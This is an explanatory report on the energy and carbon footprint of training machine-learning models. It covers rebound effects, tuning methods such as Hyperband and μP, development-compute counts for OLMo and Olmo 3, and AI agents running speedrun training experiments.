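| Use chips designed for machine learning | 2–5 times more work per watt |
| Train in a cloud data centre | 1.4–2 times less energy |
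| Pick a location with clean electricity | 5–10 times less carbon |

Multiplying the highest figures gives the headline claim of up to 100 times less energy and 1,000 times less carbon. Multiplying the lowest gives reductions of 14 times for energy and 70 times for carbon.

"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" takes as its main example the transformer, trained in 2017 on P100 GPUs in an average data centre. By 2021, Google could reach the same translation quality with Primer, a design from a later architecture search, on TPU v4 chips. Energy use fell 83-fold and emissions 747-fold. The new design cut energy use by a factor of 4.2, the chips by 13.7 and the more efficient data centre by 1.4. A cleaner grid cut emissions by a further factor of 9.

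GLaM, a Google mixture-of-experts model, was more accurate than GPT-3. Training it took 456 megawatt-hours and emitted 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about a fourteenth of GPT-3's emissions. Lower energy use cut emissions by a factor of 2.8, and cleaner electricity in Oklahoma, where GLaM was trained, cut them by a further factor of about 5.

Some of these savings can be made only once. A data centre with a PUE of 1.1 can cut its energy use by at most another 9 percent through lower overheads, and a team that already trains on a very clean grid gains little by moving again. Further large reductions would have to come mostly from better models and chips.

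Patterson and colleagues tested whether efficiency was keeping up with demand by measuring machine learning's share of Google's electricity use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The share was between 10 and 15 percent each time, although the company was doing more machine learning every year. They concluded that better technology had largely compensated for the growth.

But Google's total electricity use was rising, so a constant share still meant more energy for machine learning. The share could also have risen from 10 to 15 percent and stayed within the reported range. And the last measurement came more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

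Patterson and colleagues also cited figures showing that data centres' computing capacity grew by 550 percent worldwide between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6 percent. Energy per unit of capacity therefore fell to about a sixth of its 2010 level.

### Electricity use since the forecast

Data centres no longer follow that pattern. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives their electricity use in 2018 as about 205 terawatt-hours. *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (IANS, 2026) gives 447 terawatt-hours for 2025 and forecasts 565 for 2026.

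Data centres' electricity use rose by 17 percent in 2025, while world electricity demand rose by 3 percent, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported by the trade publication Enlit World. Data centres that focus on AI used 50 percent more than the year before, even though the energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If both figures apply to the same work, the number of comparable tasks rose about 15-fold. This is a rough estimate because people have also moved to more demanding tasks.

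None of this refutes the forecast, which covered only carbon from training, depended on everyone adopting the four practices, and runs to 2030. Data centres also run trained models and do a great deal of ordinary computing. But Patterson and colleagues offered the slow growth in data centres' electricity use as reassurance, and that growth is no longer slow.

The growth of training compute is a more direct problem for the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. In the translation example, better chips and a better data centre cut the energy per operation about 20-fold in four years, or 2.1-fold a year. If every frontier developer matched that, training energy would still grow about 2.4-fold a year. Better model designs don't change this calculation, because Epoch AI counts the operations developers use after any savings from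 design.

### How a saving can become an increase

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically reduces consumption, in a passage quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024). More efficient engines made coal power cheaper, so people found more uses for it. Economists call this growth in use the rebound effect. When it more than cancels the saving, they call it backfire, or Jevons' paradox.

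Suppose a laboratory does 100 training runs a year at 10 kilowatt-hours each, and a better method halves the energy and cost of a run. The effect on its electricity use depends on how many runs it does afterwards.

| Runs after the improvement | Total energy (kWh) | Change from 1,000 kWh | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | −50% | 0% |
| 150 | 750 | −25% | 50% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
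| 300 | 1,500 | +50% | 200% |

Wiesner and colleagues give two conditions for a direct rebound, an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people use more when the cost falls. If the number of runs is proportional to cost^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity, and cost falls in step with energy, then

total energy ∝ (energy per run)^(1−ε)

Greater efficiency reduces total energy use if the elasticity of demand, ε, is below 1, though by less than expected, and increases it if ε is above 1. A laboratory that triples its runs when the energy per run halves has an elasticity of about 1.6.

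Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency is Not Enough*, describe a researcher who speeds up a model so that it trains on one GPU instead of two, in half the time. Each trial now takes a quarter of the GPU-hours. The researcher uses the savings to train longer, add data and search a wider range of hyperparameters, and uses more energy overall than a modest search with the slower model would have taken. If the researcher ran more trials without lengthening them, energy use would exceed that of the original search once there were more than four times as many trials. Wright and colleagues call the example plausible but don't measure how often this happens.

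A fixed supply of chips limits the rebound effect. If a university's GPUs are always busy, a method that halves the time per run lets people do twice as many runs, and electricity use barely changes. The rebound is then about 100 percent, and it can go higher only if the university buys more GPUs.

The chance of a rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency, because people respond to cost rather than energy use. The electricity for Strubell and colleagues' grammar project cost less than a tenth of the project's price in the cloud. Halving the electricity alone would have lowered that price by at most 5 percent, while halving the GPU-hours would have halved it. Better models and faster chips are therefore much more likely to cause a rebound than the other two practices, better cooling and a cleaner grid.

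### Why demand might not level off

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply Jevons' argument to the forecast of a plateau. They write that a more efficient model doesn't imply lower total resource use and that the opposite is "highly plausible". As evidence of growth, they cite company reports from 2024, in which Google's emissions were 48 percent higher than in 2019 and Microsoft's were 29.1 percent higher than in 2020, though these totals include much besides AI. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, report that Google's emissions had risen to 51 percent above the 2019 level by 2024.

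Luccioni and colleagues concede that similar alarms during the dot-com boom proved false, partly because forecasters had poor data and overlooked improvements in efficiency. One forecast in their paper also looks too high. In that forecast, data centres start at 2 percent of world electricity and more than double their use by 2026. Since 205 terawatt-hours was about 1 percent of world electricity in 2018, this implies more than 820 terawatt-hours, far above the 565 now expected, though the two forecasts may not count the same facilities.

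Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency may not catch up with demand for AI as it did for earlier services. Demand for services such as search and video streaming levelled off as markets matured and people ran out of time to use them. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, keep improving with more computation in both training and use. Wiesner and colleagues therefore expect developers to put any saving straight into more computation, even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times.

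That is a prediction about demand, made without an estimate of its elasticity. Even if a model can use unlimited computation, its owner has a limited budget. The cost of chips, the supply of electricity and the value of a slightly better answer could all limit demand before the models stop improving.

### Training energy from 2013 to 2025

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, test the forecast against data on training. They took the 234 models with enough published detail from Epoch AI's database of 897 notable systems and calculated the total chip time used to train each one. For 131 models they multiplied the number of chips by the training time. For the other 103 they divided the number of operations by 27 percent of the chip's peak speed, a fraction derived from models that reported both kinds of figure. They then estimated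 the energy from the chips' rated power and added the data centre's overheads.

Energy per model rose exponentially over the period, even though chips also became exponentially more efficient. Morand and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithms in their regression, but their figures fit base 10 best. That would mean energy roughly doubled every year, while natural logarithms would mean growth of 37 percent a year. Models vary enormously around the trend, and release date explains only about a third of the variation. The researchers estimate that GPT-4, from 2023, used 32.8 gigawatt-hours, about 25 times as much as GPT-3.

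They also simulated electricity whose carbon intensity fell by 25 percent every year from 2019, and emissions per model still rose. If energy use doubles in a year while carbon intensity falls by 25 percent, emissions grow by half (2 × 0.75 = 1.5).

The evidence on energy is stronger than the evidence on carbon. Morand and colleagues assigned each model the average electricity mix of its developer's country, so their data can't show whether developers moved training to places with cleaner electricity, as Patterson and colleagues recommend. Morand and colleagues estimated emissions of 220 tonnes for BLOOM, an open language model, while published figures are between 50 and 80.

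Their test of software efficiency is weak. They measure efficiency as training operations per parameter, with lower being better. By the six-operations rule, that ratio is six times the number of training tokens, so it rises whenever developers train a model on more text, even if the model reaches a given accuracy with less total computation than a larger one would need.

Morand and colleagues also count hardware manufacturing, which accounts for 23 percent of a model's estimated carbon footprint on average and nearly all of its use of scarce metals. Newer cards do more work per watt but take more resources to make, so replacing them often shifts some of the environmental damage from electricity generation to mining and manufacturing. Patterson and colleagues left manufacturing out of their forecast, though they thought it was probably a bigger climate problem for information technology than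 running machine-learning models.

*Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from nine years and found that emissions did not rise consistently within each task. Emissions from machine-translation models peaked in 2019 and then fell. Efficiency may therefore reduce the footprint of an established task while developers use far more energy on new ones. The sample is too small and ends too early to show how emissions from training changed overall.

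### Whether efficiency caused the growth

Morand and colleagues found that models trained on more efficient chips used more energy. They describe this as consistent with a rebound effect, but the correlation can't establish one. As chips improved each year, companies also became richer, competition increased, and language models became useful to many more people. Any of these changes could have led developers to train larger models even if chips had not become more efficient. One heading in their paper nevertheless states that the rebound effect is prevalent in AI, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

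A laboratory's total electricity use does not show whether efficiency raised or lowered it. In the laboratory example, the number of runs goes from 100 to 300 while the energy per run halves, so electricity use rises by 50 percent, from 1,000 to 1,500 kilowatt-hours. If the laboratory tripled its runs because they had become cheaper, efficiency caused the increase. But if a new grant would have paid for 300 runs anyway, the old method would have used 3,000 kilowatt-hours, and efficiency saved half of that.

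Investment is an alternative explanation for the recent growth. According to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, capital spending by five technology companies, largely on data centres, now exceeds world investment in oil and gas production. Some of that spending follows from cheaper computation, but some reflects what the models can now do.

Efficiency must have made some of the growth in demand possible. Without the tenfold fall in energy per task, a 15-fold increase in AI work would have needed 15 times as much electricity within a year, and no one could have supplied it. It is not known whether total energy use is higher than it would have been without the improvements, an effect called backfire. Economists have argued about this for other technologies too. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) calls backfire at least a reasonable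 hypothesis but notes that some authors deny it.

Morand and colleagues had only observational data. A cloud provider could test whether faster training lowers researchers' total compute use by giving a random half of its academic users software that halves training time, then comparing the two groups' total GPU-hours.

### Five tests for sustainability claims

In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) accept that efficiency gains are real but propose five further tests that a company or researcher must meet before calling the whole system sustainable. The last column of the table applies these tests to Patterson and colleagues' forecast.

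| Test | Question | The 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Does the claim concern totals or only amounts per task? | It predicts a total, but much of the evidence concerns single models |
| Boundary | What does the calculation include? | Electricity for running equipment, but not manufacturing |
| Reinvestment | What happens to the savings? | The data don't show how much extra training they led to |
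| Burden shifting | Has the damage fallen or moved elsewhere? | Moving to a clean grid may leave less clean power for others |
| Governance | What ensures that total use falls? | Voluntary adoption of the four practices |

Gujral and colleagues also examined sustainability reports from Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix. All five emphasise efficiency and cleaner electricity while they expand, and none promises to use less in total. Google, for example, reports getting more than six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as five years earlier, but its data centres' electricity use rose by 27 percent in 2024. Gujral and colleagues argue that a claim that fails these tests but still presents the system as sustainable starts to function as greenwashing, whatever its author intended.

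The tests are good at separating a lower figure per query from a lower total. The governance test is less useful for judging a forecast. Failing it shows that nothing guarantees a plateau, but use can still level off without a binding limit. Data centres, for example, would have failed the test between 2010 and 2018, when their electricity use hardly grew.

Gujral and colleagues want anyone proposing new data centres to prove that expansion will reduce the total burden, and they suggest limits on energy, water and hardware. Wiesner and colleagues recommend caps on resource use or taxes that reflect environmental damage. Under a binding cap on energy, a rebound can't raise total energy use, and efficiency determines how much research fits within the limit. Wright and colleagues, despite their paper's title, also want researchers to keep improving efficiency.

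### How much of the total is training

Some of the dispute may concern only a small part of the footprint, because training can use less energy than inference, the running of trained models. Patterson and colleagues found that inference used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy and training two-fifths. Wright and colleagues cite estimates that use after release can account for up to 90 percent of a model's lifetime computation. Halving the energy used for training would save 20 percent of the total if training's share is 40 percent, but only 5 percent if its share is 10 percent.

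Trying to reduce only training energy could increase the total. Suppose training takes 10 units of energy and inference takes 90. Using 5 more units to search for a better design would lower the total if that design cut inference energy by more than 5 units. Patterson and colleagues therefore want developers to minimise the combined emissions of training and use.

To put training in proportion, they also note that GPT-3's final run used about 0.012 percent of Microsoft's electricity in 2020, but a single run is a poor guide to training as a whole. The shares they report imply that all training at Google, for research and development as well as production, used 4 to 6 percent of the company's electricity, or about 0.6 to 0.9 terawatt-hours in 2020. That is enough to train GPT-3 roughly 500 to 700 times.

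All of this is still small compared with the wider economy. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main sources of growth in world electricity demand in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). In the United States, however, data centres accounted for around half of that year's increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Academic tuning is a tiny part of either total. The grammar project's 36 tonnes are less than 0.25% of the 15,000 tonnes that Morand and colleagues estimate for GPT-4.

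### Rebound and the aims of Green AI

The 2019 proposal had three aims, and the rebound effect counts against only the environmental one. The proposal also aimed to widen access to research, so some extra use was intended. If a cheaper method lets a small laboratory train a model it previously could not afford, total energy use rises, but more people can take part in research. Masley, in *Jevons' Paradox*, notes that many discussions of AI treat the paradox as bad. Whether it is bad depends on both the emissions and what people do with the additional computation.

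Whether a comparison between methods is fair doesn't depend on the total energy used. Suppose early stopping lets a team run 400 trials for the electricity that 100 used to take, and the team runs all 400. Its emissions stay the same however it divides the trials between a new method and the baseline. If it divides them equally, each gets 200 trials instead of 50, which makes the comparison more reliable. If it gives 390 to its own method and 10 to the baseline, the comparison is unfair.

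## Tuning large language models and counting the experiments

Developers of large language models have more need than most researchers for tuning methods that use little computation, because one full training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and they can rarely repeat it. They stop weak trials early, and they tune small models and carry the settings over to the large one. Even so, where figures exist, the experiments now take several times as much computation as the final runs.

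### Stopping weak trials early

Successive halving, the kind of early stopping that Li and Talwalkar used for network designs, gives longer training only to the best candidates in each round. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) had applied it to tuning in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*. Despite the name, researchers often keep a third or a quarter of the candidates.

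Suppose a full run takes 81 units of training and the researcher starts with 81 settings, keeping the best third each time.

| Round | Settings left | Units of training each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search takes 405 units, while training all 81 settings in full would take 6,561, about 16 times as many. If each surviving setting resumes training instead of restarting, the total falls to 297.

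The method drops a slow starter that ranks outside the top third at the end of a round, however good it would have become. Suppose one setting has a loss of 3.7 after one unit and 2.7 after 81, while most of the others have 3.5 after one unit and level off at 2.9. The slow setting would win if every setting were trained for 81 units, but the method drops it in the first round. Dehghani and colleagues' large ResNet was a similarly slow starter when they trained it on the longer schedule.

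Learning-rate schedules make such mistakes more likely. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss often falls noticeably when they do. A trial that stops partway misses this drop, so a high learning rate looks worse than it is. Giving every short trial a complete schedule avoids this, but the settings that survive must then restart training, and the search takes 405 units instead of 297.

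Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) designed *Hyperband* to keep some of the slow starters from being discarded early. It repeats successive halving, each time starting with a different number of settings and a different amount of training for each. If a full run takes 81 units, the searches start with 81 settings at 1 unit each, 34 at 3, 15 at 9, 8 at 27 and 5 at 81. Together these test 143 settings for about 1,900 units. The last five settings all train in full, so any slow starters among them have time to improve. Li and colleagues reported that Hyperband could be more than ten times as fast as the Bayesian methods they compared it with.

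For a large language model, even 405 units is too much, because it equals five full training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining the larger model, the long first stage in which it learns from general text, took 1.05 million GPU-hours. Five such runs would take 5.25 million, more than the developers used for all pretraining of both sizes, including experiments.

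### Predicting good settings from small models

Developers do most of their tuning on models much smaller than the one they want. In a scaling-law experiment, they train models of several sizes, find the best setting at each size, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the best setting for the large model. The approach works because loss and the best settings often change smoothly with compute, as Kaplan and colleagues found for loss.

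The Chinese company DeepSeek published one such curve in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024):

best learning rate = 0.3118 × C^−0.125

Here C is the training compute in operations. The formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00099 at 10²⁰ operations and 0.00031 at 10²⁴, so the learning rate falls to about a third of its value when compute grows 10,000 times. With a similar formula for batch size, the batch grows about 20 times over the same range. DeepSeek used these formulas to choose settings for models with up to 67 billion parameters.

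The main risk is that the curve fitted to small models changes shape at larger sizes. Developers can check a prediction by training one or two mid-sized models, but checking it at full size requires the run they were trying to avoid. A rough prediction may be good enough if the loss changes little around the best setting.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team behind the earlier OLMo models used scaling-law experiments to choose hyperparameters and mixtures of training data. In related work on the same models, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of small models and predicted the accuracy of a 7-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model to within two percentage points on four tasks. The ladder took about 1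 percent of the compute used for the two large models.

### Hyperparameter transfer across widths

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided fitting a curve for the learning rate by changing how the network scales with width, the number of units in each layer. With this change, the best learning rate for a narrow model is close to the best for a wide one.

The reason the best learning rate normally depends on width is clear from one unit in a layer. The unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a parameter and adds up the results:

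y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The optimizer Adam changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, in the direction that reduces the error. For a single training example, these changes all push y the same way, so y moves by about

η × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

This sum grows in proportion to n. A learning rate that suits a layer with 256 inputs would therefore move the output 32 times as far in a layer with 8,192 inputs, and training could become unstable.

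Maximal update parametrisation (μP), a method developed by Yang and colleagues, scales the learning rate of these layers in inverse proportion to their width, so a rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.000125 at width 8,192. It also adjusts the starting values of the parameters and the scale of the output layer. Researchers can then run a large random search on the narrow model and train the wide one only once.

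Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train BERT-large, which has 350 million. The result beat BERT-large's published scores, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also transferred settings from a 40-million-parameter model to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. This version beat the original's published scores, and the tuning took 7 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

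These comparisons set freshly tuned models against published results, so they don't show that the transferred settings were the best possible. The published GPT-3 settings were also a weak baseline, as Wen and colleagues later found for AdamW's learning rate.

Later work has found several conditions under which simple transfer fails. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) found that the best learning rate falls as the number of training tokens grows, even if the model stays the same size, so settings from a short run can be wrong for a long one. Yang and colleagues had not expected dropout and weight decay to transfer, because the best amount of each depends on how much data there is. Transfer across depth also needs its own rules. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a set and reported compute savings of 12 to 34 percent over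 earlier methods.

Researchers also disagree about why transfer works. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that schemes other than μP also allowed transfer, and that a standard network with a separate learning rate for each type of layer did better than μP. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue that the reasoning behind μP holds only early in training, after which weight decay keeps the updates in proportion.

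The rule for transferring hyperparameters from a small model to a large one can decide the result of a comparison between optimizers, as it did in Qiu and colleagues' tests of Muon against AdamW. Even if a developer tunes both optimizers equally well on the small model, the comparison on the large model can be unfair.

### The experiments behind OLMo

The OLMo records suggest that development takes substantial compute even if a ladder of small models takes only 1 percent of the compute of the target models, because developers also run many other experiments, some at or near full size.

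The 813 development runs counted in the 2025 paper used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of energy, and emitted 159 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. The two largest model sizes account for about two-thirds of the GPU-hours.

| Size of model | Development runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 20 | 29,000 |
| 7 billion | 375 | 269,000 |
| 13 billion | 156 | 191,000 |
| Mixture of experts (7 billion, 1 billion active) | 35 | 27,000 |

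The remaining 227 runs and 164,000 GPU-hours were for 1-billion-parameter models. Development runs for 7-billion-parameter models averaged about 700 GPU-hours, so most of the 813 runs must have been much shorter than a full training run.

Morrison and colleagues measured the experiments that most reports leave out, which are H in the "Green AI" equation. They logged the power draw of one machine throughout each run and multiplied it by the number of machines. This makes their figures more reliable than estimates from a chip's rated power, though they exclude the electricity used by processors, memory and other parts of the servers.

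Morrison, Smith and Strubell break down the total for Olmo 3 by stage. The developers follow pretraining with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. They then train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation), and problems where correct answers earn a reward (reinforcement learning).

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share |
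|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours. It took a smaller share in pretraining than in any other stage because the final pretraining runs are so large, but pretraining experiments still used more GPU-hours than those of any other stage. Mid-training experiments took 39 times as much compute as the final runs. That multiple is still far below the one for Strubell and colleagues' grammar model, whose final run was very short.

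None of these figures isolates the compute used for hyperparameter tuning. Both papers include failed runs, ablations and data experiments in development along with tuning, and neither reports a separate total for tuning. Much of the mid-training work went into deciding which data to use and in what proportions. Critics of heavy tuning therefore can't cite 82.2 percent as the share used for tuning, or as waste. Some of the experiments may have been unnecessary, but a count of GPU-hours doesn't show which ones.

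The 82.2 percent also excludes about 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate and filter synthetic training data. Morrison, Smith and Strubell report those hours separately because they came from a different chip that uses less power. The estimated emissions from this work were 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs but far less than the 2,757 tonnes from development.

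### Comparing the two OLMo counts

The 2026 paper says development's share of total compute rose from about 50 percent to 82.2 percent. This understates the increase, because the 2025 paper's 50 percent figure was relative to final training, not to the total. Development used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, so development's share of the total was about a third.

| Measure | OLMo models in the 2025 paper | Olmo 3 |
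|---|---|---|
| Development share of GPU-hours | 41% | 82.2% |
| Development share of energy | 33% | 80.9% |
| GPU-hours of development per GPU-hour of final runs | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The 41 percent given earlier is development's share of GPU-hours, 680,000 out of 1.65 million. Its share of energy is different, partly because the two totals seem to cover different runs. The energy total includes a model trained on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and the GPU-hour total probably doesn't. If the other 970,000 GPU-hours had used 913 megawatt-hours, each GPU would have averaged 941 watts with overheads, more than these chips can draw. Without the LUMI model, development's share of energy is 38 percent, close to its share of GPU-hours.

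The boundary between development and final runs is also partly a matter of choice. The 2025 list of final runs includes six unreleased models trained for internal experiments. Counting their 84 megawatt-hours as development would raise development's energy use from 50 to 66 percent of the energy used for final training.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the growth in development's share to the extra training stages, each with its own settings and data to choose. Those stages explain only part of the growth, because development's share for Olmo 3 was already 68.5 percent in pretraining alone, far above the earlier 41 percent. The later stages raised the total to 82.2 percent. Another likely reason is that the earlier count covers 13 final training runs, several of them large, while Olmo 3's experiments are compared with only two final pretraining runs.

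Reasoning has increased the computing time and energy that the later stages require. During reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs generates answers while another uses them to adjust the model. Olmo 3's reasoning models produced answers of more than 10,000 tokens on average, and the GPUs that adjusted the model were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages specific to the reasoning version used 98,464 kilowatt-hours, 17 times the 5,659 used by the stages specific to the ordinary version. Generating answers took 87 percent of the energy used in the reasoning-specific stages. Every experiment with rewards or hyperparameters at this stage is just as energy-intensive, and such experiments made up 92 percent of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning.

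The total footprints also need adjusting before they can be compared. The 2026 paper gives 4,251 tonnes for Olmo 3, nearly nine times the 493 tonnes the 2025 paper gives for the earlier models. But the 2026 paper multiplies GPU energy by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers, and the 2025 paper doesn't. Without that factor, Olmo 3's total would be about 2,500 tonnes, or five times the earlier figure.

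### Research spending at three companies

Commercial developers don't publish logs like these, but their financial accounts give some indication of how much they spend on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The figures for the third, OpenAI, come from an earlier estimate.

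For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its number of operations:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. On a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilisation of 25 percent, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which costs about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

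| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The percentages are rough. Utilisation in the main training stages could plausibly be 15 to 35 percent and the price $1.50 to $3, so the estimated cost of a run could vary by a factor of almost five. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2 percent. But final runs would remain a minority of spending under all of these assumptions.

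Morrison, Smith and Strubell point out that their figure for Olmo 3, 82.2 percent, falls within the 77 to 90 percent that the three companies spent on everything except final runs. Both results support the conclusion that final runs are a small part of the total, but their closeness is partly luck because they cover different things. The companies' research spending includes synthetic data, basic research and models that they never released, while the Olmo 3 figure excludes synthetic data and covers one family of models.

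The gap should be smaller in operations than in dollars, although they write that it would be even larger. They reason that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, but this means that each dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. If a company spends 12 percent of its compute budget on final runs and its experiments reach half their utilisation, the final runs account for about 21 percent of operations.

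A company can also spend more on research compute than on serving customers. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for users. It gives no separate figure for Anthropic's final training runs.

### The price of DeepSeek-V3

The published price of a final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, though it is easily mistaken for the whole. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training, almost all of them for pretraining, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. According to the report, this covers only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments".

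In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many news reports then gave about $6 million as the cost of developing DeepSeek's AI and contrasted it with the far larger budgets of American companies. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors had other reasons to worry about demand for chips, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the misreading of the $6 million figure.

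DeepSeek's low figure of $5.576 million was meaningful when compared with the figure for another final run. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used. But another company's annual research budget is a poor comparison because it also covers experiments, salaries and hardware. If DeepSeek's final run made up the same share of research compute as final runs at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, its total research compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. This range is only illustrative, because DeepSeek has not published the total and its research served several models.

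### AI agents that run their own experiments

Until recently, the number of experiments depended partly on how many people were available to set them up. It depends less on that now that AI agents, which are language models that write code, start jobs and act on the results, can do some of this work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic completed about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their task, a public contest, was to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set loss in as few steps as possible while changing only the optimizer and related settings.

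The best agent result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining known methods. When the rules required new ideas, none of their ideas improved on the baseline.

The agents made some of the same mistakes that people make. They often tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they dropped promising methods too early. Prime Intellect cites Shampoo and SOAP as an example from the first session. In the last session, SOAP was part of both agents' best results. One agent also stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, which is the same way successive halving loses configurations that improve slowly at first.

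A larger follow-up, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 attempts by 18 models. Each attempt ran on a machine with eight GPUs and no internet access. The baseline took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The number of experiments was a poor guide to progress, according to the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Experiments | Days | Steps after 24 hours | Best result |
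|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 3,010 | 2,726 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 3,045 | 2,920 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 427 | 3.0 | 3,180 | 3,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 3,160 | 3,042 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 and made less progress. Prime Intellect attributes the differences mainly to how the models used their experiments. The better models reran experiments with borderline results using more random seeds, returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed components that had stopped helping.

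To guard against lucky results, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and reach an average loss of 3.27859, slightly below the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand. The comparison between models has a weaker safeguard. For most models, the team started at least three attempts, picked the best after 24 hours and continued it if it looked promising. Most published results therefore come from the best of several attempts, and a model that started slowly could be dropped too early. Opus 4.8 was behind GPT-5.6 Sol after a day but finished ahead of it in half the time.

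This contest suits agents partly because success is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article based on two case studies, argues that tests limited to such tasks give only narrow evidence about research in general.

The compute for a single attempt is also growing. Fable 5 used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, a research community that is preparing a benchmark for AI research agents, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 GPU-hours per attempt. The largest figure equals 3 percent of all the development compute in the 2025 OLMo count. These figures exclude the compute for running the agents, which processed 23.9 billion tokens in Prime Intellect's first study, though many of those were repeats read from a cache, which take little compute.

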